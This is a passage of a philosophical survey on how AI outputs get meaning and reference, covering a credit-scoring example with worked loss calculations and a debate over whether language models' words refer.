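This explains how the output can be wrong. The labelled cases have already fixed what the output means, whatever triggers it now, so it can be wrong if SmartCredit classifies Lucie as high risk when she is a safe borrower. The proposal also explains why the same starting network would have represented political affiliation if the assessors had sorted people by party.

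The printed words play no part in this anchoring. Cappelen and Dever point out that a system doesn't mean that Lucie is high risk just because it prints "Lucie is high risk". If the engineers had used the word "blue" for the output, the anchoring would have been the same.

The proposal depends on the assessors already knowing what "high risk" meant. It therefore explains how a machine's output can acquire a content that people already have, but not how anything comes to have content in the first place. The narrower explanation is enough for the bank, which only has to tell Lucie what her score means.

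A more serious difficulty is that the labelled cases, like the hospitals' patients, share more than one property. They were probably all high risk, but an assessor had also judged them all to be high risk, and they had all applied to this bank. When a person introduces a word, their intentions can help determine which of these properties it refers to. The new account doesn't rely on the network's intentions, so something else has to determine which property is represented.

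### Wrong labels and invented borrowers

Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that the account leaves several choices open, including how to treat mistakes in the training data. Suppose the assessors got 3 per cent of the labels wrong. Some cases labelled "high risk" then aren't high risk, although an assessor judged them all to be. A theorist could say that the output represents the assessors' judgement. Or they could say that it represents high risk despite the errors, just as Kripke holds that "gold" still refers to gold if a few of the original samples were pyrite.

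The second answer is more attractive if errors are rare and scattered, but real errors often have a pattern. Suppose the assessors marked down everyone from Lucie's district, though people there repay their loans as reliably as anyone else, and the network learned to do the same. If its output represents the assessors' judgement, it is accurate about Lucie, since an assessor would have called her high risk. If it represents high risk, it is inaccurate, and she can complain that it is false as well as unfair. Kripke's "nearly all" doesn't cover cases where a third or half of the labels are wrong.

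Engineers might also add invented applicants to the training data to cover unusual combinations of income and debt, and ask the assessors to label them. No invented applicant ever defaulted, so no causal chain leads from their defaults to the network's weights. The network may still learn well from them, much as a child can learn the word "tiger" from drawings.

One way to accommodate such cases is to say that the anchor depends on the assessors' understanding of high risk, which they learned from real borrowers. This is a substantial addition, because the labels alone no longer explain the content. In the hospital case, it would favour interpreting the content as what the labellers had in mind rather than whatever the labelled patients happened to share.

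### The scoring rule

Training also needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns each error into a penalty. Cappelen and Dever compare two common ones. Let *q* be the probability that the network gives to "high risk" for an applicant who really is high risk. It gives the remaining probability, 1 − *q*, to "not high risk". The penalties are:

Brier penalty = (1 − *q*)² + (0 − (1 − *q*))² = 2(1 − *q*)²

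log loss = −log₁₀ *q*

The Brier penalty adds up the squared errors for the two classes. Log loss depends only on the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Their example is a network that is badly wrong about an applicant and then becomes even more confident in its mistake:

| Probability given to "high risk" | Brier penalty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

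The book's Brier formula has only one term per case, which would give 0.9801 and 0.998001, but the worked example adds a term for each of the two classes. The slip doesn't affect which network does better, because the extra term only doubles every penalty.

The Brier penalty rises by less than 2 per cent and cannot exceed 2. Log loss rises by half and has no upper limit, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more severely.

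The difference can affect which network ranks higher. Suppose a test includes 100 high-risk applicants. Ninety-nine are high risk for ordinary reasons, such as missed payments. The other has a spotless record, but her only client has just gone bankrupt. Network A gives "high risk" a probability of 0.9 for each ordinary case and 0.001 for the unusual one. Network B gives it 0.85 for all 100. The two networks do equally well on safe applicants.

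| | Total Brier penalty | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | **3.98** | 7.53 |
| Network B | 4.50 | **7.06** |

Lower totals are better, so A does better under the Brier rule and B does better under log loss. A detects high risk well when it comes from a poor payment record, but misses the other kind almost completely. B detects both. If an output represents the property that training made it track, then the choice of rule has changed what the output represents, even though the applicants and labels are the same.

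Someone who thinks the labels fix the content can reject this conclusion. On this view, both outputs represent high risk because both networks were trained on cases labelled "high risk", and A is wrong about one applicant in a hundred. The arithmetic shows that the scoring rule can affect what a network detects, but the rule affects content only if content depends on what the network detects, which is part of the dispute.

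If 30 of every 100 applicants with the same file turn out to be high risk, both rules give the lowest average penalty to an output of 0.3. A network with enough data and the capacity to fit it should therefore approach the same answers under either rule. The answers differ when the network can only improve on some cases by getting less accurate on others, or when training stops early.

### The update rule

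An update rule turns the penalties into changes to the weights. Networks of this kind commonly finish by adding up a total, *z*, and converting it into a probability with the formula *q* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The update rule asks how quickly the penalty would fall if *z* rose slightly. For a truly high-risk applicant, the answers are:

Brier: 4*q*(1 − *q*)²

log loss: (1 − *q*)/ln 10

When *q* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the first figure drops from about 0.039 to 0.004, while the second stays at about 0.43. Under the Brier rule, a network that is extremely confident in a mistake gets hardly any push to correct it. If it starts out confidently wrong about people with one bankrupt client, it may still be wrong about them when training ends.

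Engineers also choose how large each adjustment should be, in what order to show the cases, and when to stop. Each choice can change the final weights, so anyone who holds that the whole training process anchors content has to decide whether these details contribute to it. It would be strange if they always did. Two credit programs that learned from the same labels and give every applicant the same score would then mean different things merely because one had learned in larger steps. More plausibly, such details matter only when they change what the network detects, and perhaps not even then.

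### Whether the score is about Lucie

So far the account covers only the predicate. Mścisławski also requires the output to refer to a particular person and attribute the property to her. SmartCredit doesn't seem to have anything like a proper name for Lucie. It would produce the same score for any other applicant whose file contained the same numbers.

Cappelen and Dever here use the theory of mental files, which they take from the philosophers Gareth Evans and François Recanati. On this theory, a person keeps something like a folder of information for each individual they think about. The folder is about the individual it is suitably connected to, for instance by sight or testimony, even if some of the information in it is false. Such connections are "epistemically rewarding", meaning they are good ways of gaining knowledge about someone.

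The theory gives a sensible answer when some of the data are wrong. Suppose a clerk accidentally copies a tenth of the entries in Lucie's file from another customer with the same surname. The file may no longer describe anyone accurately, but it is still Lucie's, because she is the main source of the information and the bank is using it to decide on her application. The human version of the theory needs adjusting here too, since a network neither sees Lucie nor hears about her. Mścisławski reports that Cappelen and Dever find they have to generalise the notion of a rewarding connection.

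A reference to Lucie and a predicate are still not enough to make a claim about her, just as writing the list "Lucie, high risk" isn't the same as claiming that she is high risk. Cappelen and Dever explain this last step with a third theory, on which an act attributes a property to something because the act's function is to produce judgements that guide action. SmartCredit's output plausibly has that function at the bank. Mścisławski counts it as a strong advantage that the theory doesn't depend on how the system is built.

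He is less happy with how the book moves from one theory to the next. When a theory fails, Cappelen and Dever adopt another without sufficiently explaining the choice, and they don't say whether the failure is permanent or whether more research might fix it. Using several theories is not a fault in itself, since names and predicates may well get their contents in different ways. But each new theory also has to be extended to fit machines, which requires more choices.

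### Maximising the interpreter's knowledge

Cappelen and Dever propose a principle for making these choices. They call it meta-metasemantic because it is meant to select a metasemantic theory, which assigns contents. It adapts the philosopher Timothy Williamson's suggestion that the right interpretation of people is, roughly, the one on which they know the most. SmartCredit may not know anything, so Cappelen and Dever consider the knowledge of the people who use and interpret its outputs. They hold that the right theory is whichever available one maximises those people's knowledge.

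The principle gives a plausible reason to prefer some theories over others. If the score meant something about the power station, the bank would learn nothing worth having from it. If it means that Lucie is high risk, and the network is reliable, the bank can learn something about Lucie. But the principle needs some way of measuring knowledge. Suppose that SmartCredit has assessed 1,000 applicants, and consider three interpretations of its outputs:

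| What the output might mean | Correct outputs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The applicant is, or is not, high risk | 850 |
| An assessor would, or would not, call the applicant high risk | 960 |
| The file did, or did not, trigger the "high risk" output | 1,000 |

If we only count true outputs, the last interpretation scores highest. But it is useless, because it means the program can never be wrong about anyone. To favour the first interpretation, we have to say that knowledge about repayment is worth more to the bank than a larger amount of knowledge about the program. Mścisławski mentions a related question from the book, whether the principle should maximise general or specific knowledge.

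Once the interpreter's interests count, content may depend on what the bank plans to do. Suppose a second bank buys a copy of SmartCredit because people with bad scores tend to accept expensive loans. It doesn't care whether they repay, since it sells the loans to investors. The interpretation that gives this bank the most useful knowledge might be "will accept an expensive loan". The same output about Lucie could then mean different things at the two banks.

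A good reply is that the principle selects a theory, and the theory assigns the content. If training anchors the output, both copies represent high risk, and the second bank draws a further conclusion from it, as someone might hear that it's raining and conclude that the bus will be crowded. Knowledge also requires truth and a reliable connection, so a bank can't make the score mean whatever it likes. For example, no plan could turn SmartCredit's output into a report on Lucie's taste in music.

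The reply works only if the principle applies only at the level of theories. But Mścisławski reports that Cappelen and Dever, in discussing mental files, conclude that what an output is about depends on the interpreter's aims. A mild version of this view is acceptable. Credit scorers exist because lenders want to know who will repay, and that general purpose could help determine what the scorers' outputs mean. A version that tied meaning to each bank's current plans would be much worse. A bank that had wrongly classed Lucie as high risk could make the output accurate after the fact by deciding that it had only ever wanted to know whether she would accept an expensive loan.

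The bank might ask why the score needs to have content. It could treat a score of 550 as evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire, and check how often people with that score have defaulted. Cappelen and Dever consider this proposal in their last chapter and answer that past scores may have matched repayment by coincidence, which would give the bank no good reason to rely on them for the next applicant. That is a fair warning, but the bank could respond by studying how the network works and testing it on new borrowers, and neither requires the score to mean anything.

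### Contents that people don't have

The 2021 theory is meant to explain how outputs get familiar contents. Nikhil Mahant, who reviewed the book for *Philosophical Quarterly*, says its essential premise is that the outputs of neural networks seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human utterances. He describes its results as "high-level, framework observations" about how an account of AI content should proceed. That description fits, because the anchoring proposal leaves most details undecided.

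In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever explore what happens without that premise. They imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic data for the cause, and picks out a pattern that includes some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent period of high pressure. The pattern may be an undiscovered disease. If it instead fits no human category, the output has what they call alien content.

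In this example, people at least know that the system is sorting things into a category, and they might learn the category from enough examples. A system that draws maps could be harder to understand. If it were free to redesign its methods, it might adopt a strange geometry and mix spatial, temporal and political relations until nobody could recognise the result as a map. Even English output might have unfamiliar content. Cappelen and Dever argue that the form of the English sentences produced by GPT-3, an early large language model, doesn't prove that they had their English meanings.

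They suggest two ways of dealing with alien content. *Bridging* means finding a human content that corresponds to it closely enough, much as a description can capture part of what a painting shows. *Integration* means acquiring the alien content. Suppose a system flashes a red light whenever it detects some unfamiliar property, and people introduce the word "gloobish". They could define it as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy but achieves little, since they still wouldn't know what the feature is. Or they could defer to the system so that "gloobish" comes to mean the property itself. That would add a new concept to their language, but it isn't clear that people can defer in this way to something that may know nothing.

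Cappelen and Dever ask whether a machine's outputs could also get their contents in a way that human words never do. Their example is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that supplied much of GPT-3's training text. They suggest only that the way the archive extracts and stores text may help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white", and they need a way to distinguish this idea from Alex's theory about the rock. When the contents themselves are alien, they can no longer test a theory by asking whether it explains ordinary truth conditions.

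They therefore ask what content is for. A causal chain, for example, may determine what "Aristotle" refers to because people use names to pass on information about distant things they know imperfectly. They then imagine an AI system that guides the world economy. Its outputs might represent probabilities over strategies in certain games, because of the simulated games it plays and the way stock markets react to it. These probabilities would count as contents if they helped to make sense of how well the system does its job. This test excludes the rock, which has no job, but it may attribute content to too many things. People also judge a thermostat by how well it does its job, but few would conclude that it has contents humans can't grasp.

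The paper also weakens an argument for the earlier theory. Kripke's and Burge's arguments start from facts about how people happen to use words, such as their willingness to let experts correct them. Cappelen and Dever now stress that people could have used words in ways that fit an internalist theory. If so, externalism about English gives only limited support to externalism about SmartCredit, which doesn't defer to anyone. The case for the latter has to rest on facts about SmartCredit's training and use.

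Alien content would also make it harder to give a machine rules. The paper's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional law that no robot may injure a human being. A system without the concept of injury couldn't follow the law as written. Its designers would have to look for a concept the system did have that depended on facts about human flourishing or played a similar role.

### Whole agents

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and goals. Their earlier book addressed the much narrower question of what makes one output of a credit scorer mean "high risk". In their 2024 paper, they still thought it plausible that even the most sophisticated AI systems had no beliefs or desires.

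They also change their method, starting with everyday observations rather than adapting a theory of reference. One such observation is that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They add assumptions about how mental capacities depend on one another, and argue from these that the system is a full agent. They say the argument doesn't presuppose functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays in a system.

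Cappelen and Dever are still unpersuaded by arguments from a system's inner workings. Some critics conclude from how a language model predicts text that it is "just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton but isn't *just* dyed linen and cotton. They used banknotes in their earlier book to make a similar point against looking for content inside a network, and in the new one they argue that mechanistic interpretability can't help people discover the mental states of language models. They also keep the earlier book's discussion of alien content, including bridging and integration.

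If ChatGPT really has goals and can act intentionally, Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to preserve a name's reference may not exclude it. The 2021 theory would then have removed the requirement as specific to humans when some machines also meet it. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that language models have intentions, so the two sides now disagree about that as well as about whether meaning requires intentions. The new argument starts from observations of a system answering questions and holding conversations. SmartCredit does neither, so the older account of training as anchoring still applies to it.

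## Whether language models' words inherit their reference from human speakers

Unlike SmartCredit's scores, the words a language model produces are ones people already used, and the model learned them from text that people wrote. If relations to the outside world can give an AI system's output its content, a language model should be one of the easier cases. Philosophers and linguists have argued about this case at length.

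Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend the most direct externalist answer. They think Kripke's theory of names may apply to language models as it stands, whereas Cappelen and Dever thought its human-specific details had to be removed before it could apply to machines.

### The argument from the history of words

If ants crawl through sand in lines that happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", their trail means nothing. But if Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend, he says something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's sentences are more like the trail or the message.

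Many people would say that a language model's words don't refer to anything. A model trained only on text has never seen or tasted an apple and could not sort apples from oranges. It receives strings of symbols, and nothing in the shape of the string "apple" connects it with a fruit. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch recounts a well-known version of this worry by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus may learn to use "coconut" exactly as they do, but Bender and Koller hold that it would not know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word to anything there.

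Mandelkern and Linzen's reply has five steps:

1. Suppose that Luke first heard of Peano from a one-sentence article, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. Luke's message is still about Peano, just as people in Kripke's story of Gödel and Schmidt still talk about Gödel.
2. So a speaker can refer to something with no experience and little knowledge of it.
3. What makes Luke's word refer to Peano is its history, the chain of speakers that leads back to him.
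4. The text that language models learn from has the same kind of history, because people wrote it and used its words to refer to things.
5. So a model's lack of experience and knowledge does not prevent its words from referring. They refer if the model's use of them has the right connection to that history.

The last step is conditional, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that models meet the condition. They think that depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, and they take chatbots' fluent conversation as some evidence that it does. Their claim also concerns only words. A model's word "Peano" might refer to Peano even if the model itself never refers to anyone.

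The last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages by reading his brainwaves. In time he learns to write sentences like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably accept that he has joined our speech community and is writing about Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation does not rule out reference, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a person who presumably means what he writes, and critics doubt that a model means anything.

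### Whether a history picks out one thing

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, disputes step 3, denying that a word's history is enough to explain what it refers to. His test comes from the theory of contrastive explanation, according to which to ask why something happened is to ask why it happened rather than something else. A good answer cites a difference between the two cases. For example, paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about a tenth of them. If John has paresis and José and Maryan do not, his untreated syphilis explains why he developed it and they didn't, provided neither of them had untreated syphilis.

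Ostertag then asks two questions about the word "water":

- *Why does it refer to H2O rather than XYZ?* Its history on Earth involves H2O and has never involved XYZ. This is a real difference, so the externalist has an answer.
- *Why does it refer to H2O rather than oxygen?* Wherever people used the word around H2O, there was oxygen too. The history leads back to both, so it doesn't explain why the word refers to only one of them.

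An externalist might appeal to experts, since chemists apply "water" to pure samples of H2O and never to pure samples of oxygen. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure. Even in the laboratory, what they count as water varies. A chemist who wants a warm bath for a reaction will accept any ordinary mixture of isotopes, but one running an isotopically sensitive experiment won't. The externalist would have to explain how ordinary speakers defer to the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that anyone can explain this without bringing back the beliefs and abilities that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

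SmartCredit's training cases raised the same difficulty when they shared several properties at once. Ostertag is right that causal contact alone can't resolve it, but it affects people's words as much as models' words. English speakers settled long ago, probably through their intentions or the way they sorted samples, that "water" refers to the liquid and not to one of its ingredients. Someone who learns the word today does not have to settle this again. Mandelkern and Linzen can count those earlier intentions as part of the word's history, and they describe training text as having a history of "referential use", which is more than causal contact.

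Philosophers still disagree about whether each new user of a word must also intend to use it with the same reference as the speakers they learned it from. Kripke thought so. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so they aren't referring to the emperor. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

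### Whether the model needs an intention of its own

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need a speaker's intentions every time someone uses them. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes that she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, even though her listeners understood it differently.

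Hattiangadi and Schoubye find that the meaning of many ordinary sentences also depends on the speaker's intentions. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 cm if the speaker means tall for his age. When a model without intentions outputs such a sentence, nothing determines which reading is correct, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the sentence doesn't express anything in particular. They extend the point to all words, because any string could mean anything in some possible language, and a speaker has to adopt the conventions of one of them.

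They don't require speakers to think about conventions, only to have implicit attitudes like a child's: concepts that correspond to words, and thoughts that cause the child to speak. They argue that language models lack even these. A model's tokens are frequent strings of characters, which need not be meaningful units. The string "bat" gets the same code whether it stands for an animal or a piece of equipment. A model that learns to predict such codes would at most have implicit beliefs about the codes, not about bats.

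The point about ambiguity is weaker than it looks, because a model starts with the same code for both senses of "bat" but then combines it with information from the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar example, "Kim won't eat the kiwi", and cite research on BERT, an early language model, in which the vectors for different senses of a word fell into separate clusters. This doesn't show that one cluster is about birds and another about fruit, but an externalist doesn't need it to. If the model produced "kiwi" through processing it learned from sentences about birds, the word can inherit its reference from those sentences. The externalist then has to rely on a fact about the model's internal workings to say which of the two histories the word inherits.

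Names shared by many people are harder to account for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model learned about the name, a theory on which names refer to their main source implies that the name refers to the boxer even in a message telling another Muhammad his credit score. The natural answer is that the current conversation determines whom the name refers to. Koch suggests that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message and keep that user's reference for the rest of the chat.

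One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples also supports the opposing view. Sita overhears a remark about a bat without learning which kind, and later says "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They agree that "bat" in her sentence means whatever the first speaker meant, even though she may not know what that was. They think such cases are rare among people. But if a word can get its meaning from somebody else's intention even once, a language model's words might always get their meaning that way.

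Koch gives the fullest defence of this idea, assuming for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. He separates learning a name from using it later. People usually produce familiar names automatically, so it would be too strict to require a fresh intention each time. It is enough that they have not decided to use the name differently. Learning a name requires more, because something has to ensure that the learner will go on using it as others did. In people this is an intention, and in a language model it is training, which adjusts the model until it uses words as the texts use them. Kripke wanted to exclude cases where people knowingly give an old name a new use, and a model built to continue human text does not do that. Koch extends the argument from names to words such as "water", "tiger" and "money".

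Training can replace this intention if the intention only serves to keep later uses of a word in line with earlier ones. But if the intention is also what makes a string of sounds or letters an act of speech, training has not replaced it. Kripke's remark about the aardvark fits the first reading well, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples about Sita favour the second.

### New sentences made of old words

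Even if single words keep their reference, language models combine them into sentences that nobody has written before. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald ask how such sentences could inherit a meaning. They start from a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's output can have meaning only derivatively, as a photocopy does. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare because of its causal link to what the author wrote.

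They compare three programs:

- *A random word copier* picks single words from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its reference. But if the words happen to line up as "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that is a fluke, and the sentence as a whole means nothing.
- *A name swapper* takes a sentence and replaces each name with another name. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.
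- *A modern language model* reliably produces intelligible text after training on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish after training on gibberish. So Lederman and Mahowald think that it passes on what holds a sentence together, as well as the individual words.

They add that the size of the units doesn't matter. If a program that worked letter by letter reliably produced real words, those would still be words. This is also a good answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection that models process fragments that are not meaningful units.

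Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. They imagine a language, English*, with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would plausibly have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. That is probably right, but an externalist will treat it as another Twin Earth case and say that the second model's words have English* meanings. A photocopier also makes identical marks from an English page and an identical English* page, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally keep the meaning of their originals. So a machine can pass on meanings without being sensitive to them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still deny that a language model alters its sources little enough to count as passing on their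 meanings.

### Names with nothing to inherit

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own account. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to choose a historical figure and state facts about that person under an invented name, so that they could guess who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model invented the name as asked, nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

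In a second version, a model draws a new picture with keyboard characters, names parts of it and describes it using those names. Even the things named did not exist until the model drew them. If the new names refer and the model has no intentions, the reference must come from some other human source. Lederman and Mahowald consider four such sources.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have argued that the feedback people give during training connects a model's outputs to human goals. But models that never received such feedback also write text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that these models could do the naming task well enough.

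*The designers.* A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the reading still refers to that temperature because the thermometer's maker intended all its readings to work that way. A chatbot's designers may have a similarly general intention. But suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the name "Marion Starlight" referred to someone only when the second team's model produced it.

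The user who writes the prompt may intend the new name to stand for the person described, but the name may not need that intention to refer. Lederman and Mahowald judge that it would still refer to Robespierre if a machine feeding the model random prompts hit on this one by chance.

Another proposal is that readers give a model's words their reference. This has been described as the best option for someone who denies that models have intentions. Its weakness is that readers can interpret almost anything, including a sentence formed by wind in sand. Cappelen and Dever's principle, which favours interpretations that give people knowledge, can exclude this case because the wind's marks are random. The principle has more trouble excluding a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like the word "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from the croak,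 even though the frog is not speaking English.

These counterexamples are less damaging if a word's reference can come from different sources on different occasions. In the actual guessing game, a user had asked for a name and was ready to use it for whoever the text described. The random-prompt case shows only that a user's intention can't be the whole explanation, and it relies on a judgement about an odd situation, which not everyone will share.

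The surrounding words might also determine what a name refers to. Koch mentions in passing that models could in principle introduce names by giving a description. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to whoever fits the facts in the text, and the words in the description, such as "Committee of Public Safety", would have inherited their meanings in the usual way. This explains a good deal, but on the standard theory somebody must intend the description to fix the name's reference. The description is also imprecise, since most of those facts also fit Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day as Robespierre.

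The remaining possibility is that the model itself intended the name for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald defend this using interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation in this sense makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. An apple's "desire" to fall is not a good explanation, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has the desire. But suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then says that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict these answers far more easily by assuming that the model believes what it was told than by calculating them from its weights.

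If models have intentions in this sense, the ordinary theory of naming covers "Marion Starlight" without changes. Cappelen and Dever's later view that ChatGPT is a full agent would have the same result. But many philosophers reject interpretationism, and even those who accept it would have to give up this explanation if the model's answers about Starlight kept switching between historical figures.

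Lederman and Mahowald take the new names that models invent as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. That evidence is only as strong as the judgement that the names refer, and anyone who already denies that models have intentions can reject that judgement too. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a compromise on which most of a model's output inherits its meaning but its invented names refer to nothing. A drawback is that someone who guessed that such a name stood for Robespierre would be wrong, because the name would not stand for anyone.

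### Whether words refer at all

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from the internalist side. They first try to limit the argument's scope. A name like "Peano" has a history that leads back to a man, but it is unclear what "democracy" or "love" would lead back to, except concepts in people's minds. "Here" and "us" need a speaker who is somewhere and has someone in mind. This restriction is fair, but the argument still covers most of what people want to check in a model's output, such as claims about named people and kinds of things.

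Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is to the assumption that words refer. They think it is people who refer, by using words, and that a word on its own is more like an instruction to the mind. The marks on Luke's phone and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, but the reader infers different things about who produced them. Baggio and Murphy also argue that sentences describe the world as people conceive it, using the example of two men, John and James, hunting each other. We can say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John unathletically but skilfully. No single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so they conclude that the contrast comes from human thinking more than from the event. An externalist can easily reply that there were two chases, one by each man.

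If Baggio and Murphy's general view is right, human words don't refer either, so the view gives no special reason to doubt that a model's words refer. But they think models differ from people in also lacking the mental systems through which people refer. An internalist theory of meaning therefore does not automatically imply that language models' words have meaning.

They do see a practical problem with saying that a model's words refer to nothing. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, people want to say that this is false. But if "Peano" refers to nobody in that sentence, the sentence is false only under a reader's interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this consequence and say that readers only pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text.

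Baggio and Murphy prefer to say that a model's text can be *about* something without referring to it. A summary of physics papers is about electrons if it would have been about electrons had a person written it. This lets us check the summary against the facts, but its subject matter still comes from human usage. Their account is therefore a weaker version of the horizontal explanation they set out to criticise.

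### Where the parties stand

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the positions by the kind of semantics they attribute to language models. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, for example that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns relations between words and the world. It might depend on internal causes, such as a model's map of how things are related, or on external ones, such as its training data.

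| Position | Inferential semantics | Reference from internal causes | Reference from external causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No | No |
| Internal structure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chains of communication | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbots only | Yes | No | Only with human feedback |
| Søgaard's own view | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Søgaard puts Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch; Lederman and Mahowald; and Cappelen and Dever under "chains of communication". He puts Baggio and Murphy under "inference only" and Coelho Mollo and Millière under "chatbots only". He does not discuss Hattiangadi and Schoubye, but they belong under "syntax only". They deny that even a model's "and" means *and*, because the logical rules for the word could equally describe an electrical switch. Ostertag fits none of the rows because he rejects one argument for reference and leaves others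 open.

The classification is useful, but it concerns what models understand, and several of these authors make claims only about words. The difference affects one of Søgaard's objections to relying on external causes alone. He points out that a model might learn nothing from its training text except that capital letters often follow full stops. It would have the same causal connection to the text as a good model, yet nobody would say that it understood English. This is a strong objection to a theory of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen can accept it, because words can refer even when the machine that produced them doesn't understand them, as the words on a photocopy do.

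In another of Søgaard's examples, two models learn from the same text but start from different random weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on the link between slamming and doors, and the other on an accidental link between Benny and doors. Søgaard thinks the first understands the sentence better, though their external histories are the same. The word "door" presumably refers to doors in both outputs, so a theory of inherited reference does not distinguish the two models. An engineer would need to distinguish them to predict how each will complete a sentence about Benny and a window.

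Even a correct account of how a model's words refer leaves open what the internal states that produce them represent. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to Shakespeare, although nothing inside the photocopier represents him. Likewise, a model's use of the word is not enough to show that any of its activations represent him.

The theory of names doesn't extend easily to those activations. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether GPT-4 was representing Robespierre or Saint-Just while it wrote about Marion Starlight. The history of the words on the screen is the same either way, so the investigator would have to study the model's activations. But the model didn't copy those from its training text, as it did its words, and no earlier speaker used them to refer to anyone. If a pattern of activations is about Robespierre, something other than inheritance from human speakers has to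 explain why.

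## Theories that combine information, use and history

Brain states, like a network's activations, can't inherit their reference from earlier speakers. Philosophers have worked for decades to explain what makes brain states about anything, and most of their theories appeal to what causes a state, what the state then does, and often how it came to exist. These theories therefore need facts from both inside and outside the system.

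### Information and use

Chalmers finds two principles behind most of these theories. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. These may be present conditions, or those in which the animal evolved or the network learned. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex fire when there is an edge at a particular angle in front of the eyes, so they represent such edges. According to the use principle, a state represents whatever it directs later processing and behaviour towards. For example, if a state makes an animal seek out water, that suggests the state represents water.

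There is a standard way to measure information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the formula for mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise at learning the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A lamp that always shows how the coin landed removes all of that surprise, so it carries 1 bit of information about the coin, while a lamp that flickers at random carries none.

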